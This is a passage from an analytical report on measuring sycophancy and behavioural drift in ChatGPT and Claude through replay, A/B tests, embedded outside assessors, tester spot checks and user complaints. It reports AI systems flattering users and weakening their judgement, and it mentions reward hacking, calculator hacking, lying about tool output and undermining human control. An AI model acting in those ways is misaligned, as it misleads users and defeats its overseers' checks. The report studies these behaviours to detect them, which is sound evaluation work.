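One possible reason is that replay regenerates only a single reply. Dependence can build up over many exchanges, but in a replay the old model has written all the earlier replies, and the candidate may carry on in the old model's tone. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but that finding was about the estimates in general, not dependence specifically.

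Their error analysis suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, it also wrote the earlier replies, so the comparison with GPT-5.2's conversations includes the effect of the old model's tone. Such differences would have made no forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, but the forecast for emotional reliance was wrong by a factor of 3, so some of the error must have come from the simulated product. The forecasts were also too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, which points to a general fault.

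The dates could also have contributed. The replayed conversations took place between 11 December and 31 January, and the team measured the real rates between 12 and 26 March. People may have brought different problems to ChatGPT over the holidays than in early spring.

A company can reduce the effect of a simulation fault that affects both versions by replaying the conversations with each and comparing the two simulated rates. For example, the real rate of harassment under GPT-5.2 was 56.0 per 100,000 replies, and the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which would suggest a fall of about a third. But the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, so the simulation showed almost no change. The real rate rose slightly under GPT-5.4, to 63.4.

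### Using replay to look for sycophancy

OpenAI describes replay as a general technique that could measure any property of a deployed model. Replay can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, but sycophancy is far more common than that. OpenAI already has a sycophancy grader, since it scored GPT-5 with one and used the scores in training.

The old model's replies are a bigger difficulty. If the old version was candid, a more flattering candidate may follow the candid replies already in the conversation. Suppose the old version flatters in 10% of its replies, and the candidate flatters in 20% when it has written the whole conversation but in only 13% when it takes over from the old version. Replay would show a rise of 3 points even though users would get a rise of 10. Replay can also understate an improvement, because a more candid candidate may go along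 with flattery in the old replies. Scoring the replies to opening messages separately would help, since the candidate then has no earlier replies to follow.

Replay would probably have exposed the sycophancy of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o if OpenAI had graded the replies for flattery. Users noticed the problem within days in ordinary conversation, and replay would have tested the model on such conversations before launch. Without a flattery grader, detection would have depended on the automated audit for new problems, and there is little evidence that this audit works. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but they already knew about the behaviour when they ran the test.

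### Sycophancy in live Claude conversations

Anthropic measured sycophancy directly in live traffic. It took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations, filtered it for unique users to leave about 639,000, and studied the 38,000 (6%) that asked for personal guidance. Health (27%) and work (26%) were the largest topics, and relationships accounted for 12%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. The overall sycophancy rate was 9%, but it was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total by these figures.

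Anthropic traced the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to users pushing back. People pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback adds 9 points to the rate in every area, 6 points more pushback would raise it by only about half a point, and the gap between relationships and other areas is about 18 points. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or most of the gap comes from something else, such as Claude hearing only one side of the story.

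The company then invented relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

Anthropic tested the resulting models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, with a harder form of replay. It chose conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, then had the new model read part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so this makes it harder to change course. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and both new models also improved across all personal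 guidance. In one conversation, a user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing, much as ChatGPT users had asked about their IQ in April 2025. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge.

This stress test is good evidence that the new models can recover from a bad start, but it probably exaggerates the general improvement because Anthropic picked only conversations in which older models had failed. OpenAI's mental health tests have the same weakness. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between generations.

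With the mix of topics measured in Claude's live traffic, 200,000 replayed conversations would include about 12,000 requests for guidance. By the sample-size formula given earlier, that is enough to detect a rise in sycophancy from 9% to about 10%. Only about 1,400 of those requests would concern relationships, too few to detect a rise smaller than about 4.5 percentage points. A company that cares most about relationship advice would do better to replay extra conversations on that topic and report them separately.

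Anthropic reported the 9% as a single figure for two months and didn't break it down by model, so it doesn't measure drift on its own. Anthropic could track drift in actual use by repeating the analysis after each release with the same grader and reporting the rates by topic. OpenAI came closer to this when it measured sycophancy in live traffic around the launch of GPT-5.

### What outsiders can replay

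Independent researchers can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The best-known collection, WildChat, holds 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates of real misbehaviour rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

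Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors from using public data were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to long tasks with tools, such as lying about a tool's output, than for the others. Sycophancy occurs mostly in conversation, so WildChat might suit it better. Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which made grading somewhat less accurate, but a grader can usually recognise flattery from the reply alone.

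WildChat has other weaknesses that matter more for sycophancy. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, which leaves little room for flattery to build up or for a user to object. People who know that their chats will be published may also be less likely to discuss personal matters such as their marriages. OpenAI ran its WildChat replays through the full system it uses for its safety measurements, but an outsider would have to use the developer interface, where Klem and Peters found sycophancy rates quite different from those in the apps. An outside replay of WildChat could still reveal a large change between two versions, but it would be a poor measure of how often ChatGPT's users encounter sycophancy.

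Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the two methods gave almost the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality, including ordinary faults such as excessive compliance. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 Thinking with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check does little to rule out that bias.

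### Outside assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies began admitting outside assessors, who could in principle check replay results against private data. Their published assignments are mostly about other risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Sycophancy could fall within that remit but isn't mentioned.

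OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Neither this task nor the other assessors' terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), mention sycophancy. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed. Because METR sets its own priorities within that run, it could choose to look at flattery.

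These priorities match GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Sycophancy mainly affects the public, which helps explain why it came lower on the list.

The nonprofit research lab Transluce has the most relevant assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scores used in training). If OpenAI shares its sycophancy test, Transluce could check whether the test would catch a regression like the one in April 2025.

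Transluce's access is narrower than Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with his pledge of "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an unreleased model was more sycophantic than the current one, it could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, but it couldn't warn the public before launch.

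## Live experiments on users

Replaying old conversations with a new model shows what it would write, but no user reads those replies. To learn how people respond to a new version, a company runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Because the choice is random, the groups should differ only in the chatbot they use, and any difference too large for chance is an effect of the new version. In an A/B test, the new version also writes every reply in a conversation, not just the last one as in replay, so flattery can build up.

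OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small number of users after a candidate update has passed safety checks. In May 2025 it listed three kinds of results it looked at. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks show whether users approve, but only for those who click. In a side-by-side comparison, a user picks the better of two replies to the same message, which removes differences between users but tests only one reply at a time. Usage patterns cover everyone in the test but are hard to interpret. A person may come back because the chatbot solved their problem or because it made them feel clever. None of these measures shows whether a reply was accurate or helped the user.

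### How approval can hide flattery

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 85% of flattering replies and 70% of all others. The old version flatters in 5% of its replies and the new one in 20%. Overall approval is

approval = 70% + (85% − 70%) × share of flattering replies

which gives 70.75% for the old version and 73% for the new one. Engineers who see only the total can't tell this gain of 2.25 points from a real improvement in the answers.

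Extra flattery can even hide a decline. In the last row below, the update has also made every kind of reply 2 points less popular.

| | Approval of flattering replies | Approval of other replies | Share of flattering replies | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 85% | 70% | 5% | 70.75% |
| New version | 85% | 70% | 20% | 73% |
| New version with worse replies | 83% | 68% | 20% | 71% |

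Users like the worse version less on both kinds of reply, yet it beats the old version overall.

A rise in flattery is also harder to detect through the resulting rise in approval than by grading replies directly. By the sample-size formula for offline tests, detecting a rise in approval from 70.75% to 73% takes about 6,300 ratings in each group. Detecting the rise in flattery, from 5% to 20%, takes about 70 graded replies in each group, or about 300 if the grader is wrong 17% of the time.

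All of this depends on the invented 15-point gap between flattering replies and other replies. Two sets of experiments have measured both how people rate a sycophantic chatbot and how it affects their judgement, but their results on ratings conflict.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested the effect of sycophantic advice on 2,405 Americans. Some of the researchers also built ELEPHANT.

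In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said the poster was not at fault. Each participant read a reply that either backed the poster or agreed with the Reddit readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

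In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The approving chatbot backed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

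The table gives the effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
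| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the approving chatbot made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that compared these two chatbots in an A/B test would therefore have chosen the more harmful one.

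The messages participants wrote to the other person are further evidence that the replies had an effect. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Tone and source made no significant difference to people's judgement of the conflict, so a developer who only made the chatbot less gushing would probably leave this harm in place. Asking users wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the first version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants described the approving chatbot as objective about as often as the disapproving one.

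The biggest weakness is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of the harsh chatbot as much as a preference for flattery. In the live chat, the harsh chatbot may even have deserved its lower ratings, because it condemned participants when nobody had established that they were in the wrong.

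The live chat experiment also had no control group that skipped the chatbot conversation. Participants rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after talking to the approving chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. If they would have given a rating of 5.0 without any conversation, then the flattery raised ratings by only about 0.2, while the criticism lowered them by about 0.8.

### Thirty everyday and economic decisions

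Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. In one, people had $3 and chose how much to give to a stranger, knowing that the gift would double but had a 10% chance of being lost. Others were about investing, estimating a tax bill or supporting a policy. Most of the decisions involved real money.

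Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to no conversation, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same system prompt, except that the sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Either could run on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. After a conversation of up to four minutes, participants made their final choice.

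To see whether a chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Among people who had no conversation with a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot gave 77% supporting arguments and narrowed the gap by a statistically insignificant 0.03.

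The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic but still moved people away from their first inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann think the arguments on the other side, though fewer, were often ones people had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

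The sycophantic chatbot seems to have been a worse adviser than the ordinary one. It reduced errors less, although the difference was not always statistically significant, and made people more certain of their choices. A company that measured users' confidence in an A/B test would have favoured the sycophantic version. Of the three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people's choices moved, and flattery was the weakest predictor. A grader that looks only for compliments would therefore miss much of what influences people's decisions.

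After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same one in a future task. They didn't know which version they had used.

| | Effect of the sycophantic instruction | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wants the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

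The sycophantic instruction slightly lowered all three measures, though the effect on wanting the same chatbot again could be due to chance (p < 0.10). About 65% of people chose to keep the same chatbot.

### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is that the experiments compared different parts of the same range of agreeableness. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that condemned people with one that approved of them, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with a more agreeable one. Both results would follow if ratings rise as a chatbot becomes less critical, level off, and then dip once it agrees too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level of agreement users like best.

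The subject matter probably also plays a part. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend has a self-image to protect and enjoys approval even when it is inaccurate, whereas someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus wants the right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is at stake. Each participant in their experiment also used both kinds of chatbot, which made excessive sycophancy easier to notice, while participants in the other experiments used only one.

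The approval an update gains from extra flattery therefore depends on the version it replaces. Making a blunt chatbot agreeable should raise approval, as in the invented example. Making an agreeable one more flattering may lower approval slightly, so the A/B test would give only weak evidence against the update. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, detecting a drop of 0.07 takes about 3,500 ratings in each group.

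Other improvements in the same update can hide the drop in ratings that sycophancy causes. If the effects in the table simply add up, an A/B test that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 and added the sycophantic instruction would still show a rise of about 0.1 in the usefulness rating, even though the instruction itself lowers it. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o also combined several changes, so its good A/B test results don't show whether users liked the flattery or something else.

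### Grading the replies in each group

The simplest fix is to add a sycophancy measure to the test. The company runs the same grader on a random sample of replies from each group and compares the shares marked as sycophantic. It can also split approval by the grader's label. In the invented example, this would show that the new version with worse replies had lost 2 points of approval on each kind of reply, although its overall approval had risen.

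OpenAI did this kind of grading in early A/B tests of gpt-5-main in 2025. Compared with the GPT-4o model then in use, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and by 75% for paying users. Both figures are close to the 64% in OpenAI's offline test, so the improvement seems to have carried over to real conversations.

OpenAI published the relative falls in sycophancy but not the rates themselves. A fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, which users would notice, or from 1% to 0.3%, which most would not. Detecting the first drop would take about 200 replies per group, and detecting the second would take about 2,100. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic for both free and paying users, detecting the difference between their results would take about 12,000 replies to each kind of user.

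OpenAI also doesn't say which grader it used. If it was the one used in GPT-5's training, using replies from real traffic would not protect against any blind spots the model had learned.

Counting replies as if they were independent can make the result look more certain than it is, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

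1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of replies sampled from each user and r is how strongly those replies resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 20 replies per user and r = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so a test that needed 2,200 replies now needs about 6,400. Sampling one reply per user avoids the problem.

If a flattering version draws people into more personal conversations, the effect measured by the A/B test will include the extra chances to flatter. This is the right measure for a company that wants to know what its users will experience. To find out whether the model has become more sycophantic on the same kind of message, the company can compare only replies to the first message each user sent after joining the test.

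### When live and offline results disagree

OpenAI has since used A/B tests to look for rarer problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the live results often differed from the offline ones. The table compares each model with the GPT-5 version it replaced.

| | Offline test | Early A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
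| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |

OpenAI explained that the offline tests were close to a worst case. They mostly used very long conversations in which an older model had already behaved badly, while the A/B tests measured how often problems occurred in ordinary use. A model could therefore be better than its predecessor in everyday conversations but worse at recovering from one that had gone wrong.

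Offline tests and live experiments also disagreed twice in 2026 over self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, reports that the new model scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on two offline tests, with 0.895 compared to 0.923 on one and 0.911 compared to 0.920 on the other. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in its live experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

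On 6 August, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports how successive updates scored in conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. Each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Model (a higher score is better) | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
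|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant after the May update | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant after the June update | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.911 |

OpenAI reported that Sol's failure rate on self-harm rose from 3.3% under the June update to 9.9%, a statistically significant regression. In the live experiment, the company saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It again released the models and promised to investigate.

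Failure rates for emotional reliance were low but changed by large proportions between versions. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 3.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, 1.2% and then 1.1% after the May and June updates, and 3.9% for Sol. If these changes are real, the May and June updates fixed a problem that returned with Sol.

OpenAI described Sol as largely comparable to the June update on emotional reliance, which implies that the rise in the failure rate from 1.1% to 3.9% was not statistically significant. By a simple test, that would be true only if each rate came from fewer than about 240 independent replies. The actual number of replies may be much larger, because replies in the same conversation aren't independent. Even so, a test that can't detect a more than threefold rise in the failure rate is too small to detect most drift.

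Scores for the same model also changed between the two documents. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on self-harm in March and 0.816 in August, a bigger difference than the regression OpenAI reported for Sol. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, so the August scores, which cover all six models together, are better evidence of drift.

### What a live test can miss

A regression may appear offline but not in a live experiment because the new model is worse only in extreme conversations that few users have. ChatGPT's other safeguards may also hide it. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content on the model alone, whereas an A/B test measures the whole product. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI wrote that it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If ChatGPT does this in both groups of an A/B test, the same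 safer model answers those conversations and the groups look alike. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened in the August experiment.

The live test may also have been too small. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2025 that its early live measurements had wide error bars because the harms are rare and the A/B tests were small. Williams and colleagues found about 12.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 Thinking. If an update doubled that rate and OpenAI graded 100,000 replies from each group, it would expect about 13 cases in one group and 25 in the other. That difference would reach statistical significance only about half the time. If the grader also wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless replies, it would add about 100 false cases to each group, and the test would usually miss the change.

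The people affected are also few. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. An A/B test with 10,000 people per group would include about 15 such users in each, and a few unusually heavy users could change the result. "No increase observed" is therefore weak evidence about rare harms unless the company also reports the smallest increase it could have detected. OpenAI did not report how many users were in the August experiment or how long it ran.

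Sycophancy is easier to measure because it is much more common, but a short test can still mislead because flattery may please people at first and annoy them later. In another invented example, users initially approve of flattering replies 15 points more often than other replies, and this gap falls by 5 points each week. If the old version flatters in 5% of replies and the new one in 20%, the new version's approval would be about 1.9 points higher over a two-week test but 0.75 points lower in the fifth week. Effects on friendships and habits may take even longer to appear, and detecting them takes trials lasting weeks.

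A larger or longer test would catch more, but it would also expose more people to a version that might harm them. That is a good reason to rely on offline tests for self-harm, and to treat a clear offline regression as a warning even when the live experiment shows no problem. For milder, more common behaviour such as flattery, a small live test with graded replies is usually enough.

OpenAI keeps measuring sycophancy after launch, when it has far more replies to grade. But by then nearly everyone has the new version, and a change in the rate may come from a change in what people ask. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for a few weeks would let OpenAI compare the two versions over the same period.

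## Expert judgement and user complaints

An A/B test counts clicks and return visits, and a grader marks only the behaviour that its criteria describe. People who talk to a chatbot can notice changes that nobody thought to measure. A company's testers can do this before a release, and its users can afterwards.

### What a spot check involves

At OpenAI, experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec well do spot checks. They spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch and consider whether its replies feel helpful and respectful and fit the spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this involves "judgment and taste".

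Many users also test models by talking to them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, and found that 82% had done so. Most often they tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' replies side by side. About 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

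Testers can catch a change in a chatbot's manner because they see whole conversations and remember the previous version. Suppose an update makes a chatbot open nine replies in ten by praising the question, up from two in ten. A grader that checks whether the advice is sound would pass every reply, and no single compliment would look alarming. A tester would notice the habit within minutes, and the company could then write a test for it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, found that some work this way. One participant used early vibe checks to decide what to look for, then put a set of replies in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

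Spot checks are poor at finding rare faults. If ten testers read 50 replies each, there is a 61% chance that none of them will see a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies. Testers may also use the chatbot differently from its customers. Lambert suggested that many people at leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special model versions, so they may not see what the average user gets.

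### Why testers are easy to overrule

Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. Such warnings come from a few people, aren't quantified and often don't say what is wrong. Lambert describes how hard it is to identify the fault in an odd model, and how testers can end up trying to convince themselves that it is good or bad.

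Dislike of a new tone is also hard to distinguish from a real fault. Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models and listed the qualities people judged, including clarity, tone, trustworthiness and how human the model seemed. Sycophancy was not a separate category, so a tester uneasy about flattery may well describe it as a problem of tone.

Careful testers can disagree because they ask for different things. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge coding answers from the point of view of different kinds of programmer. The simulated beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on standard problems, 8% on neutrally reworded problems, and 94% on problems reworded to suit a beginner. Real beginners might vote differently, but a company with two testers could easily get opposite verdicts on the same candidate.

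### Giving the warnings a weight

A company can treat each tester as a crude test with its own error rates. In an invented example, ten testers judge every update independently. Each calls a sound update "off" 10% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If p is the chance that one tester objects, the chance that at least three of the ten do is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

This gives about a 7% chance of three or more flags for a sound update and 83% for a bad one. Suppose that 5% of updates are bad. Out of 10,000 updates, 500 would be bad, and 416 of those would get three or more flags. So would 667 of the 9,500 sound ones. The chance that an update with three or more flags is bad is therefore 416 / (416 + 667), or about 38%.

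With a 38% chance of being bad, the update is still more likely to be sound, so cancelling it would be premature. But the risk is nearly eight times what it was before the testers reported, which justifies a delay for further tests. If the company then ran a sycophancy test that catches 80% of bad updates and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, the chance that the update is bad would rise to 91% if it failed and drop to 12% if it passed. At five major updates a year, the rate in GPT-4o's first year, the rule would delay only about one update every two years.

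The exact number of flags matters a great deal.

| Testers who object, out of ten | Chance that the update is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 or more | 92% |

Lambert quotes a rule from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." In this example, three or more objections would be wrong 62% of the time. They would still be worth acting on, because an extra test does much less harm than a bad launch.

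The calculation assumes the testers judge independently. If nine of them repeat what the first one thinks, ten objections are no more evidence than one, and the chance that the update is bad is only 17%. If this happens in half of all reviews and the testers judge independently in the other half, the chance is 28% when three or more testers object. Testers should therefore write down their verdicts before they discuss the model.

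A change of style can also weaken the result. Suppose a sound update has a new tone that makes each tester 25% likely to say it seems off. Three or more would object to 47% of such updates, and if every sound update were like this, the chance that a flagged one was bad would be only 8%. More specific questions would help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* has eight items that a judge scores after reading a conversation, and three language models have also applied it to 838 conversations. Testers who used it could report that they disliked the tone but saw no more flattery than before.

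Nobody can know the 10% and 40% in advance, but a company could estimate them by having testers try old versions, including ones it withdrew, alongside new candidates without telling them which is which. With only a few known bad versions the estimates would be rough, but they would be better than deciding at each launch meeting how much weight to give a tester's unease.

### Comparing two models blind

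A blinded comparison can combine people's judgement with a usable sample size. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators compare it with GPT-4o in 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own personal prompts, such as requests for life advice or venting, and read both models' replies under random labels. They then rated each model on 13 criteria, gave written reasons and said which model they preferred. The work took 750 hours, or nearly an hour per conversation.

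Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and had no preference in the other 9%. Surge calls this a "clear preference", but if people liked the two models equally, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eight. Evaluators marked GPT-4o as having a sycophancy problem 9% of the time and GPT-5 only 2% of the time, a difference far too large to be chance.

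An overall vote would have hidden this, since the more sycophantic model did at least as well. The method of collecting votes may also have helped GPT-4o. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Surge's evaluators did both. Other people judging the same conversations might have been less charmed by replies that praised someone else.

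Surge has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluators catch things that benchmarks miss, though it paid for the study and no AI developer took part. The study also used the developer interface, where both models can behave differently than they do in ChatGPT. Still, the design would suit a company checking an update. About 160 conversations would be enough to detect a rise in sycophancy problems from 2% to 9%, according to the sample-size formula for offline tests. That would take about 140 hours at Surge's pace.

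### The outcry over GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Complaints filled Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users complained about losing a way of working, and others felt they had lost a companion. One user, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". By Sunday 10 August Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and he admitted that removing it so suddenly was a mistake.

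Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) counted the complaints in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of 137,154 posts. People posted about 700 times a day in the week after the release, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. About 27% of the posts expressed frustration with the new version, objected to losing GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, whereas OpenAI's own research had classed only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as social or emotional.

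*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work, with some overlap. About two-thirds did neither.

In August 2025, sycophancy had fallen both in OpenAI's tests and in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, but users were complaining about the loss of GPT-4o's warmth, among other things. A company that measured sycophancy by the number of complaints would have wrongly concluded that it had become much worse. The company would have had to read the complaints to see what users objected to.

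### Changes that draw no complaints

Complaints can also miss a problem, since people who enjoy being flattered have little reason to object. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by giving it deliberately bad business ideas, rewording a question to hint at a different answer, or trying the same prompt on another chatbot or an older version. Others valued the agreeable replies, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation. Negative sentiment appeared in 9.46% of the discussion and positive sentiment in 9.96%. These figures are rough because they come from counting keywords and emotional words, but they don't suggest that users as a whole would complain.

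Dai and colleagues found a change that produced few complaints. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Many were happy, and a fifth of the therapy posts included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

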